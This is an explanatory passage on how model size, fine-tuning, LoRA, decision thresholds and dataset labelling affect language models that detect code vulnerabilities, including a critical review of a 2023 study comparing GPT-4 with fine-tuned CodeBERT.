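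### Size and the recall of obscure facts

Loss is an average, so it does not show what a larger model has learned that a smaller one has not. Part of the difference is factual knowledge. Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (first published April 2026) aims to measure how many obscure facts a model can recall and to estimate the model's size from the result.

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. A language model wrote 401 of them. Another 557 came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and many of these ask for the founding year of a town, journal or museum. A further 345 ask for the research field of a named computer scientist and one piece of that person's work, and the remaining 97 are hand-written or supplementary. Bojie Li sorted the questions by running them on a ladder of six models. A question belongs to the tier of the first model that answers it correctly:

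| Tier | First model to answer correctly | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | undisclosed |
| 7 | none | |

Another model graded the answers. In the revised version of the study, wrong answers and refusals score zero, and a model's result is the average of its seven tier scores. Bojie Li removed 89 questions with ambiguous or wrong answers, leaving 1,311.

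The scores of 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, fall close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their size. Each tenfold increase in parameters adds about 16 percentage points, so each doubling adds about 5. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91).

Bojie Li compared total and active parameter counts for the 41 mixture-of-experts models in the set. Total parameters gave an R² of 0.67 and active parameters 0.41. This makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts, since questions about a bridge in one country and a journal in another may go to different experts.

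The fitted line can also be used to estimate a closed model's size from its score, but only roughly. When Bojie Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, half the predictions were off by a factor of less than 1.5, and 86% were within a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by about 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by about 3.2. For GPT-5.5, which scores 82.6%, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. For GLM-5.2, which Li did not use in the fit, the estimate is about 1 trillion, against a reported 753 billion.

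The same line can be applied to the two GPT models in the 2023 vulnerability comparison. GPT-4's score of 68.6% corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, with a range that reaches 2 trillion and so includes the usual figures of 1.7 or 1.8 trillion. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 62.2% corresponds to about 245 billion, with a range of roughly 77 to 780 billion. The 7 billion inferred from the model's width is far below that range. If 7 billion is correct, the line's estimate is 35 times too high, whereas the worst miss among the open models was sevenfold. Both estimates could still be right if the model is a mixture of experts, or if the two methods measured different versions of it.

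### Problems with the recall study

In *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026), two researchers who post as Sturb and LawrenceC reran the code from the first version of the study and found two problems. That version took off points for wrong answers, and according to the paper a tier's score could go below zero, but the code raised negative tier scores to zero. This mostly helped small models, which guess more often when they cannot answer. Their higher scores flattened the line relating score to size, so a high score produced a much larger size estimate. The researchers also flagged 131 questions, 9.4% of the total, as ambiguous or wrong. After they fixed both problems, the estimates for the largest closed models fell from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

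Bojie Li accepted the criticism in a reply and explained that AI agents had produced the paper and code in about four days without outside review. The reply lists twelve reasonable combinations of scoring rule and calibration set, which give estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. The revised paper drops the penalty for wrong answers and reports ranges.

Dropping the penalty created a new bias, because models now lose points for refusing to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On tier 5, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. The estimate for cautious models is better read as a lower bound.

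Bojie Li's selection of questions also creates some of the correlation with size. He dropped questions that a smaller model on the ladder answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates, because he thought their answers were probably ambiguous. Some will have been, but on others the smaller model may simply have done better, so the R² of 0.91 somewhat overstates the relationship. An older result that he cites suggests the relationship itself is real. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found an R² of 0.98 between accuracy on rare facts and the logarithm of size within the BLOOM family, whose models were trained on the same text.

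### The densing law

Results on other tests differ. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that capability per parameter was rising very quickly.

Xiao and colleagues defined a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference series would need to reach the same score, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. To find the effective size, they trained small reference models of 5 million to 828 million parameters and fitted a formula much like the 2022 scaling law to the models' loss on the test answers. Most of these small models scored no better than guessing, so the researchers used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve from loss to score. On such a curve, a drop in loss may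 not change the score at first but may raise it a great deal later.

Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open base models (pre-trained but not tuned further) on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reached about 3. The highest recorded density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. About four months after Mistral-7B's release, a model with 2.4 billion parameters matched it. A later announcement, Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, extends the record to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls about elevenfold each year.

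Xiao and colleagues attribute much of this growth to more and better training text. Llama-1 trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion. For the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, that is nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, almost a hundred times the Chinchilla ratio. In the 2022 formula, the loss from limited text shrank while the number of parameters stayed the same.

Xiao and colleagues also say that the main weakness of their measure is its reliance on the five tests. Some developers tune their models to such tests or train on text that contains the questions, so part of the rise in density may come from more test preparation.

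### Facts that need room and skills that compress

If the densing law applied to obscure facts, newer models would recall more of them than older models of the same size. Bojie Li tested this on 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 by fitting their recall scores to the logarithm of their size and their release date. The densing law would imply a gain of about 1.29 percentage points a month at fixed size. The fitted gain was 0.13 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true gain could be zero.

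This result held up in every alternative fit that Sturb and LawrenceC tried on the first version's data, including fits that allowed for differences between developers or removed the models used to sort the questions. But they object to the study's claim to have falsified the densing law, which Xiao and colleagues never meant to cover the recall of rare facts.

One could also object that the densing law describes the best model at each date, while Bojie Li's fit describes the average model. He made the same kind of fit for four well-known tests, however, using the scores that developers publish, and some of them do show a strong trend over time:

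| Test | Content | Models | R² with size | Change per month at fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bojie Li's questions | obscure facts | 93 | 0.910 | +0.09 points |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | 0.904 | +0.03 points |
| MMLU | exam questions | 30 | 0.705 | +0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 25 | 0.689 | +0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 30 | 0.520 | +1.99 points |

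Among models of the same size, scores rose about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and almost not at all on the two purely factual tests. The SimpleQA row includes only ten models, so it is weak evidence by itself. Size also predicts GPQA scores much less well than factual scores, as one would expect if newer small models keep catching up with older large ones.

Bojie Li explains the contrast by dividing what a model learns into facts and skills. A fact such as the founding year of a small town cannot be worked out from anything else. If the year could be any of about 500, storing it takes about 9 bits. Earlier studies he cites estimate that a language model can store 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter, so one founding year takes up 2.5 to 4.5 parameters, and better training cannot reduce this much. A skill is different because one rule covers many cases. A model that has learned to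 add does not need to store every sum. Better training may find a more compact form of the rule, allowing a smaller model to do what once took a larger one.

Recall of obscure facts rises with total parameter count. It has barely improved at fixed size in almost three years, while scores on reasoning tests have improved a lot. The idea that some parameters hold facts and others hold skills is an interpretation of these measurements. Bojie Li writes the total as a sum of such shares, but he did not measure any of them.

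Training data could also explain the flat trend, since a model recalls a fact only if its training text states it often enough. In one subset of Bojie Li's questions, the number of views of an entity's Wikipedia page strongly predicted whether models could answer. Founding years of journals were much easier than founding years of towns, presumably because publication data repeat the journals' years. Developers may have had little reason to add text about obscure towns, as one reader of Sturb and LawrenceC's analysis suggested. If so, recall would stay flat even if the models had room for more facts. Some of the improvement on reasoning tests may also come from training on similar questions, which would make skills look more compressible than they are.

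Finding a vulnerability probably takes both general rules and facts about specific libraries. The rule that copying text of unknown length into a fixed buffer is dangerous applies to many functions, and a model of CodeBERT's size may easily be large enough to learn it. But if the code of a little-used library function is not in the input, the model has to have stored whether that function frees its argument, and a larger model is more likely to have done so.

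## What fine-tuning changes in a model

Fine-tuning uses labelled examples to train a pre-trained model to produce the answers that a particular test counts as correct. The model learns partly about code and partly about the test itself from these examples.

### From a function to two scores

CodeBERT reads `greet` as tokens and returns a vector of 768 numbers for each. The classifier uses only h, the summary vector of the start marker. The output layer that fine-tuning adds, called the classification head, multiplies h by its 2 × 768 weights, W, and adds two constants, b:

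z = Wh + b

The result is two scores, z₀ for "not vulnerable" and z₁ for "vulnerable". As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out, a function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the probability of "vulnerable" is

p = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁)

Only the difference between the scores matters. If `greet` gets −1.5 and 2.0, the difference is 3.5 and p is 0.97.

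Training compares p with the label. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, write out the usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss. For one function it is

−ln(p) if the label is "vulnerable", and −ln(1 − p) if it is "not vulnerable"

and the training loss is the average over all functions. If the label on `greet` is "vulnerable", a p of 0.97 costs 0.03. If the label is "not vulnerable", the same answer costs 3.5.

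After each small batch of functions, the training software calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This updates about 125 million weights across the head, all 12 layers and the embeddings. Chen and colleagues used batches of 32 functions and went through the training data ten times. Every 1,000 steps they measured performance on a separate validation set and kept the best version.

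The head is tiny, so most of the change has to happen in the layers beneath it. Devlin and colleagues note that BERT's summary vector does not meaningfully represent the input before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains the layers to gather the relevant information in that vector. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* cites evidence that other tokens and earlier layers still hold useful information that the vector lacks.

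The same procedure works on a decoder. Chen and colleagues attached the head to the last token of their GPT-type models because only that token has attended to the whole function.

### LoRA

Moving every weight is cheap for CodeBERT and very expensive for a model with 175 billion parameters, which also needs a full new copy of itself for every task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed freezing the pre-trained weights and training small matrices beside them. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Where the original model multiplies an input x by a matrix W₀, the adapted model computes

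W₀x + (α/r) × BAx

For a model of width d, A shrinks the vector from d numbers to r, and B expands it back to d. The rank r is often 8, and the constant α sets the strength of the addition. B starts as all zeros, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, an engineer can add the product of B and A into W₀, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

Each adapted matrix needs 2 × d × r trainable numbers. Hu and colleagues mostly adapted the query and value matrices, which makes two per layer. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a width of 12,288, rank 8 gives

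2 × 192 × 12,288 × 8 = 37.7 million

trainable parameters, or about 0.02% of the model. The same recipe on a network of CodeBERT's dimensions gives 2 × 24 × 768 × 8, or about 295,000, which is 0.24%.

Fine-tuning greatly improved GPT-3's accuracy on MNLI, a test that asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Full fine-tuning reached 89.5% and rank-8 LoRA 91.6%, while GPT-3 with six worked examples in its prompt scored 40.6%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. All three started from the same 175 billion pre-trained weights. GPT-3 was not trained to follow instructions, so a current model would probably do much better from a prompt.

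LoRA does not always match full fine-tuning, according to the comparisons reviewed in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026). Across more than 100 tasks on the small model T5-base, LoRA scored about two points lower on average. On Llama-2-7B, LoRA adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning, while rank 256 matched it on instruction-following but not on continued pre-training.

In *Parameter-Efficient Multi-Task Fine-Tuning in Code-Related Tasks*, Haque, Afrin and Mastropaolo (2026) fine-tuned code models with rank-8 updates to seven matrices per layer and stored the frozen weights in four bits, which lets a 7-billion-parameter model train on a single ordinary graphics card. A user can write part of what fine-tuning teaches into a prompt, so their argument that prompting adapts a model only superficially is too sweeping.

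### The form of the answer

A detector learns four things from labelled examples: the form of the answer, how much evidence to require before flagging code as vulnerable, what the dataset's makers counted as vulnerable, and which patterns are associated with flaws in this kind of code.

The form of the answer is the easiest thing to supply without fine-tuning. An encoder with a two-label head can only return two scores. A decoder may follow a question about code with an explanation, a repaired version of the code or another question, because it learned all of these continuations from its pre-training text. A larger decoder has learned more of them, but size alone does not make it produce the one the tester wants.

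*LLMs in Code Vulnerability Analysis* (Sultana, Afreen and Eisty, 2026) tested ten open models of 7 to 22 billion parameters. The prompt asked for "Yes" or "No", but the models often wrote long replies and occasionally returned nothing usable, so the researchers had to write search patterns to extract the answers. The fine-tuned models mostly scored higher, but besides examples of the answer format, their training data also included developers' commit messages, which the researchers had removed from the prompts.

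A precise prompt solves much of this. It can list the labels, specify a fixed structure and rule out extra text, and models trained to follow instructions usually comply.

### The decision threshold

A detector normally raises an alarm when p is above 0.5. Whether that cut-off is sensible depends on how common vulnerable functions are where the detector runs, and a function's code contains no information about that.

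If an engineer fine-tunes a model on equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless functions and then runs it on code where 1 function in 34 is vulnerable, the model's probabilities need correcting for the new mix. PrimeVul, a dataset from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), has this mix, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the correction, which follows from Bayes' theorem. The engineer multiplies each label's probability by the label's new share divided by its old share, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

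The rule is simpler in odds. The odds that a random function was vulnerable were 1 to 1 in training and are now 1 to 33, so the engineer has to divide the model's odds by 33. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so this means subtracting ln 33, or about 3.5, from z₁ − z₀. In the `greet` example, the difference falls from 3.5 to about zero, which lowers the model's probability that the function is vulnerable from 97% to about 50%.

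| Probability from the 1:1 model | Odds | Odds divided by 33 | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.27 | 21% |
| 97% | 32 | 0.98 | 49% |
| 99% | 99 | 3 | 75% |

An engineer can get the same result by leaving the scores alone and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 33/34, or about 0.97. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) cites a proof that this adjustment gives the best possible classifier when only the mix of labels changes. This is a strong condition, because the vulnerable functions must look the same in both places, and so must the harmless ones. The model's probabilities must also be accurate, and Sipka and colleagues note that neural networks tend to be overconfident.

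Training on the skewed mix instead teaches the model the base rate, but it makes learning harder. A model that ignores the code and gives every function a 50% probability of being vulnerable has an average loss of 0.69. If it gives every function a probability of 1/34, its loss falls to 0.13 and its accuracy is 97%, though it flags no vulnerable functions. Most of the easy reduction in loss therefore comes from learning to predict "non-vulnerable". In one of Chen and colleagues' runs, the text encoder RoBERTa called every function non-vulnerable until they halved the learning rate.

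Guo and colleagues found milder versions of this when they fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on nine sets of C functions. On code from Asterisk, a telephone system, CodeBERT was 99.77% accurate but caught 44% of the vulnerable functions, which works out to four out of nine. Its average loss was 3.75 on the vulnerable functions and almost zero on the harmless ones.

A detector that rarely raises alarms isn't necessarily making a mistake. If false alarms and missed flaws are equally harmful, 0.5 is the right cut-off for accurate probabilities. But a missed flaw is usually far more harmful. If it is 33 times as harmful as a false alarm, the detector should flag anything with a probability above 1/34, which cancels the shift of 3.5 in log-odds.

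The right cut-off can be hard to find in practice. Guo and colleagues tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 on a validation set and used the best one on the test set. In four of the nine sets, CodeBERT then found no vulnerable functions. They attribute this to differences between the validation and test functions. No other remedy they tried worked best in every case, though duplicating vulnerable functions in the training data gave the best F1 in most cases.

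A larger pre-trained model has the same problem, because the base rate and the seriousness of a mistake depend on the task. A prompt can state both, but a "Yes" or "No" reply gives the user no score to adjust. Some interfaces return the probability of each possible next token, which lets the user set a cut-off as for an encoder.

### Labelling conventions and domain patterns

Datasets also differ in how their functions are labeled vulnerable. Chen and colleagues label every function that a security fix changed. PrimeVul uses stricter rules. One labels a function vulnerable only if it was the only one the fix changed, and another checks the function against the description in a public vulnerability database. A harmless function that a developer tidied up during a fix is therefore labeled vulnerable in Chen and colleagues' dataset but probably not in PrimeVul.

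A model fine-tuned on either dataset learns to imitate that dataset's labeling rule as far as the code allows, which raises its score on the test set. It can also learn accidental patterns in the dataset that have nothing to do with security. A prompted model answers the question in its ordinary sense, so a larger one may answer it better and still disagree with the labels. A prompt can state a convention such as "count a crash caused by a null pointer as a security flaw", but a rule such as "a security fix once changed this function" doesn't help, because the function's text does not contain that fact.

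Domain patterns are closer to real knowledge of security. They include which of a project's helper functions release memory and which checks its developers tend to forget. Larger models can help here because they recall more obscure facts, but only facts that were in the pre-training text, which did not include a company's private library. A prompt can supply the library's documentation or source code if someone knows which parts to include.

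Fine-tuning teaches these patterns only as far as the examples cover them. In Guo and colleagues' tests on the chat program Pidgin, CodeBERT kept missing one overflow flaw, and four remedies for data imbalance did not help, because the training data had no flaw of that type. Coverage is not always enough, though. On the image library LibTIFF, CodeBERT missed flaws of five types it had seen in training.

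Patterns learned from one set of code may also fail on another. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) tested detectors on pairs of functions before and after a repair, drawn from different projects, periods or kinds of flaw than the training pairs. Accuracy fell by more than 35 percentage points in total, approaching chance, as the functions' embeddings moved further from those of the training examples.

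### Prompted and fine-tuned models on security bug reports

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Security Bug Report Prediction* (Soltaniani, Razzaq and Ghafari, January 2026) shows several of these effects together on a related task, deciding whether a bug report describes a security problem. Bug reports are mostly ordinary prose, so the results are only indirect evidence about code.

The researchers used reports from five projects. Chromium, the browser behind Chrome, supplied 41,940, of which 1.9% concerned security. Derby, Camel, Ambari and Wicket supplied 1,000 each, and the share concerning security ranged from 4.7% to 17.9% by project. For each project, the researchers fine-tuned on the older half of the reports and tested on the newer half.

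They fine-tuned four small models with an automatic search for good training settings: the encoders BERT and DistilBERT, and the decoders DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters) and Qwen2.5-Coder (0.5 billion, with LoRA). They gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, a prompt that defined the two labels and fixed the form of the answer. These are the averages over the five projects:

| Model | Method | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmless reports flagged |
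|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | prompt | 74% | 22% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-4.1 | prompt | 23% | 26% | 22% | 5% |
| DistilBERT | fine-tuning | 36% | 75% | 47% | 1% |
| BERT | fine-tuning | 34% | 58% | 41% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | fine-tuning | 30% | 51% | 35% | 3% |
| DistilGPT-2 | fine-tuning | 20% | 23% | 21% | 6% |

Soltaniani and colleagues summarise this as a trade-off in which prompted models catch more security reports and fine-tuned models raise fewer false alarms. However, the 74% recall and 22% precision they quote for prompted models are for Gemini alone. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 caught less than a third as many security reports. The prompt specified the form of the answer but not the threshold for flagging a report, so each model applied its own.

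The fine-tuned models' low average recall is to be expected, since they were trained on skewed data that the researchers did not rebalance. But results varied widely between projects. On Chromium, which had 371 security reports in its training half, the four fine-tuned models caught 70% to 79% of security reports with a precision of 83% to 90%, while Gemini caught 91% with a precision of 9%. Of the 437 security reports in Chromium's test half, Gemini found about 400 and raised some 3,900 false alarms. DistilGPT-2, the weakest fine-tuned model on average, found about 345 and raised roughly 65 false alarms.

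The other four projects had only 24 to 82 security reports to learn from. DistilBERT's recall on these projects was 19% to 39%, and Gemini's was 63% to 78%. A general model that needs no training examples has a clear advantage when so few are available.

Soltaniani and colleagues also tried adding solved examples to the prompts, drawn at random from the training half, and found no significant change. Gemini's F1 on Wicket went from 31% to 29%. A few examples can show a model what an answer looks like, but they give it very little information about a base rate of 2% or a project's habits. Because the study reports each model at a single cut-off, its results can't separate a model's ability to distinguish the reports from the effect of its cut-off.

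### What fine-tuning cannot add and what it can overwrite

Fine-tuning cannot supply information that the input lacks, such as the code that calls `greet`. The 512-token limit also removes context, especially from vulnerable functions, which tend to be longer. *StagedVulBERT* (2024) reports that the limit truncates 17% of all functions in Big-Vul, a widely used C and C++ dataset, but 39% of the vulnerable ones. When the flaw is in the missing part, fine-tuning trains the model to label harmless code as vulnerable.

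Fine-tuning cannot correct wrong labels. If a harmless function is labelled "vulnerable" and the model gives it a 0.03 probability of being vulnerable, the loss is 3.5, over a hundred times what it would be with the right label. So the more confident the model is in the right answer for a mislabelled function, the more strongly training pushes it toward the wrong one.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities the model already had, because the same weights serve many purposes. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT on several language tasks one after another. By the end, accuracy on the earlier tasks had dropped by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5% for full fine-tuning, because it had learned less to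 begin with.

The learning rate may explain part of that contrast. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) found on GPT-2 that full fine-tuning also forgets less when the learning rate is lower, and that at its best settings it generally learns more and forgets less than LoRA.

Forgetting hardly matters for an encoder that will only classify functions, but it matters more for a GPT-class model that is also expected to write and explain code. For such a model, LoRA has a practical advantage at any learning rate because it leaves the original weights intact, so an engineer can get the general model back by removing the added matrices.

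## The 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with models 14,000 times smaller

The ratio of 14,000 comes from a short paper that Michael Fu, Chakkrit Tantithamthavorn, Van Nguyen and Trung Le of Monash University published in October 2023. They compared gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 with fine-tuned code models on four tasks: detecting vulnerable functions and the lines at fault, naming the type of flaw, estimating its severity, and writing a repair. The fine-tuned models did much better on all four. The researchers concluded that large models need fine-tuning for this work, whatever their size.

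### Data, models and prompts

Three of the tasks use Big-Vul, a dataset of 188,636 C and C++ functions from 348 GitHub projects. Its makers marked 10,900 of them, or just under 6%, as vulnerable. Each vulnerable function has a flaw type from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

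The researchers trained the fine-tuned models on 80% of the data and used 10% for validation and 10% for testing. According to *AIBugHunter* (Fu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2023), the group splits Big-Vul at random, so functions from the same project can appear in both the training set and the test set. For repair, the researchers used about 5,500 pairs of vulnerable functions and patches from Big-Vul and a similar dataset, CVEFixes, split 70/10/20.

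The main competitor was the group's own tool, AIBugHunter, an extension for Visual Studio Code. It contains four separate models, so the figure of 120 million parameters covers only one of them. The detector comes from *LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) and is a CodeBERT model with a classification head, fine-tuned in about seven hours on a single graphics card. To find the faulty lines, it ranks each line by the sum of its tokens' attention scores. Two more copies of CodeBERT predict the flaw type and the severity, and an encoder-decoder called VulRepair writes the patches.

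Fu and colleagues also fine-tuned plain CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for every task. For classifying flaw types, they added VulExplainer, a method designed for the many types with few examples.

The GPT models got essentially one prompt per task. The detection prompt described the task and the form of the answer. The prompts for the other tasks included the fact that the function was vulnerable, and the model had to give the ten most suspicious lines, a vulnerability type from a list of candidates, or a CVSS score between 0 and 10. Only the repair prompt contained solved examples. It had three, because the patches had to follow a special format.

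### Results

The last column below gives the score of a simple rule that ignores the code, worked out from the dataset's published statistics.

| Task and measure | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned models | Rule that ignores the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions, F1 | 10% | 29% | 94% (AIBugHunter) | about 11% |
| Faulty line among the top ten | 25% | 65% | 99% (AIBugHunter) | roughly 50% |
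| Flaw type, accuracy | 13% | 20% | 62–65% | 26% |
| Severity, mean squared error (lower is better) | 5.4 | 5.85 | 1.8–1.86 | 3.8 |
| Repair identical to the developer's | 0% | 0% | 7–30% | 0% |

These scores are for two GPT models from 2023. OpenAI has released several generations since then, and the table does not show how the current models would do.

**Detection.** Flagging every function would give an F1 of about 11%, so gpt-3.5-turbo's 10% shows no useful ability with this prompt, while GPT-4's 29% shows some. *Pros and Cons! Evaluating ChatGPT on Software Vulnerability* (Yin, 2024) reports almost the same F1 for gpt-3.5-turbo, 10.6% on a sample of 13,425 Big-Vul functions. But Yin also fine-tuned AIBugHunter's detector on the rest of Big-Vul, and it scored only 26% on the sample. Sampling differences may explain some of the drop from 94%, but defects in Big-Vul probably explain more.

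Vulnerable functions in Big-Vul have about four faulty lines on average, and in the median function 7% of lines are faulty. Picking ten lines at random from a 60-line function with four faulty lines finds at least one of them 53% of the time. GPT-4's 65% on this measure is therefore modest, and gpt-3.5-turbo's 25% is worse than guessing, perhaps because it miscounted line numbers or did not follow the template. AIBugHunter's 99% is hard to interpret. A year earlier, Fu and Tantithamthavorn had reported 65%, the same as GPT-4's score, for the same ranking method on the same dataset, and the 2023 paper does not explain the improvement.

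In the AIBugHunter paper's test set, 228 of 879 vulnerable functions are labelled CWE-119, a broad category for operations that stray outside a memory buffer. Always answering CWE-119 would therefore be right 26% of the time, more often than GPT-4. Another 87 functions have narrower labels for out-of-bounds writes or reads. The flaw in `greet` fits both CWE-119 and the out-of-bounds write label, but the scoring accepts only one answer. A fine-tuned model learns which label the dataset tends to use, while a prompted model has to guess.

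The severity scores in the dataset have a standard deviation of 1.95, so always predicting the mean, 6.18, gives a mean squared error of 1.95², or 3.8. Both GPT models did worse. They may also have answered on the wrong scale. The prompt asked for CVSS version 3.1 scores, but the AIBugHunter paper by Fu and colleagues explains the dataset's scores in terms of "Partial" and "Complete" impact, which are version 2 categories that version 3 dropped. Yin used version 2 ratings for Big-Vul. A mismatch would not affect the fine-tuned models, because they learn the scale from the labels.

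**Repair.** A patch counted as correct only if it was identical to the reference. Suppose the developer repaired `greet` with

```c
snprintf(buf, sizeof buf, "%s", name);
```

and a model proposed

```c
strncpy(buf, name, 15);
buf[15] = '\0';
```

Both patches stop the overflow, but the model would score zero. Fu and colleagues also used BLEU and METEOR, which measure partial overlap with the reference, and the fine-tuned models led on those too. But these scores also depend on resemblance to the developer's patch, whether or not the code works.

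Still, the strict measure is probably not the only reason for the zeros. Yin asked gpt-3.5-turbo to repair 46 functions that each had one faulty line, and counted a success if the model fixed that line and the statements around it. The success rate was 20%, or 24% when the prompt pointed out the relevant lines. Yin also compared the patches with the developers' fixes by hand and found only one correct patch without this hint and two with it.

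### Size, training and labelled data changed together

Fu and colleagues argue that the GPT models did not acquire the necessary security knowledge in pre-training, and that fine-tuning is therefore essential despite their scale. To test that, one would want to vary size and training method separately. Here is what the study has for detection:

| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| About 120 million parameters | not tested | 94% |
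| gpt-3.5-turbo | 10% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 29% | not tested |

GPT-4 and the fine-tuned detector differ in size, architecture, pre-training data and task-specific training. The detector was fine-tuned on about 151,000 labelled functions from Big-Vul, while GPT-4's prompt contained none. Any of these differences could have produced the gap, so the study cannot show that size did not help. It's quite possible that size helped a lot but labelled data helped more.

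The two GPT models got the same prompts, so comparing them is the closest thing to a test of size. GPT-4, presumably the larger, was better at detecting flaws, locating the faulty lines and identifying flaw types, but slightly worse at estimating severity. This is weak evidence that size helps, because OpenAI also changed other things between the two models.

The claim that fine-tuning would help the GPT models is plausible, since fine-tuning improved GPT-3's results on MNLI without changing the model's size. But the study provides no direct evidence, because it did not include a fine-tuned GPT model.

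Fu and colleagues write that fine-tuning the GPT models was impossible because OpenAI keeps the weights private. That was no longer quite true, because OpenAI had launched a service that fine-tunes GPT-3.5 Turbo on a customer's own examples without releasing the weights, and had announced that GPT-4 would follow in the autumn. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI now lets users fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo for specific tasks* (2023) dates the launch to 22 August, two months before the paper came out, though the experiments may well have been finished by then. OpenAI also said that in early tests a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo matched or beat the ordinary GPT-4 on some narrow tasks, but it has an obvious interest in selling the service.

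### Better prompts

Using a single prompt is a separate problem. Zhou, Zhang and Lo (2024), in *Large Language Model for Vulnerability Detection*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 against a fine-tuned CodeBERT, and their results show how much the prompt can matter. They do not cite Fu and colleagues and seem to have worked in parallel.

The 2023 comparison used C and C++ functions from security fixes. For every vulnerable function, it included a random function from the same file that the fix had not changed, so half of the functions in both the training and test sets were vulnerable. CodeBERT trained on 7,683 functions. The test set had 368 functions from 20 projects, but GPT-4 was tested on only half of them to save money.

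The comparison covered 11 prompt set-ups for GPT-3.5. With a plain description of the task, the model called every function non-vulnerable. Telling it that it was an experienced developer, or giving it the names of the project and the file, changed nothing. Solved examples helped. One set came from the CWE catalogue and illustrated the 25 most dangerous types of flaw. Others came from the training data, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the function being classified.

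| Model | Test functions | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, task description only | 368 | 50.0% | undefined | 0% | undefined |
| GPT-3.5, three random and three similar examples | 368 | 62.7% | 76.3% | 36.8% | 49.7% |
| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 368 | 60.3% | 62.3% | 53.3% | 57.3% |
| GPT-4, task description only | 184 | 60.3% | 67.3% | 40.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4, examples of dangerous flaw types | 184 | 75.5% | 73.7% | 79.3% | 76.4% |
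| CodeBERT, fine-tuned | 184 | 56.0% | 57.3% | 46.7% | 51.5% |

GPT-3.5 with examples had higher precision than CodeBERT but lower recall. GPT-4 with the catalogue examples beat CodeBERT on every measure. Its accuracy was 75.5%, against 56.0% for CodeBERT, a lead of 19.5 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues report this lead as 34.8%, which is the relative difference.

GPT-4's lead over CodeBERT depends on one prompt. The other three prompts tested gave accuracies of 59% to 61%, three to five points above CodeBERT, and on 184 functions a gap that small could easily be chance. The prompts were also compared on the test set itself, which favours whichever prompt happens to suit those functions. As the paper points out, GPT-4 may have seen some of the test code in pre-training, which nobody outside OpenAI can check.

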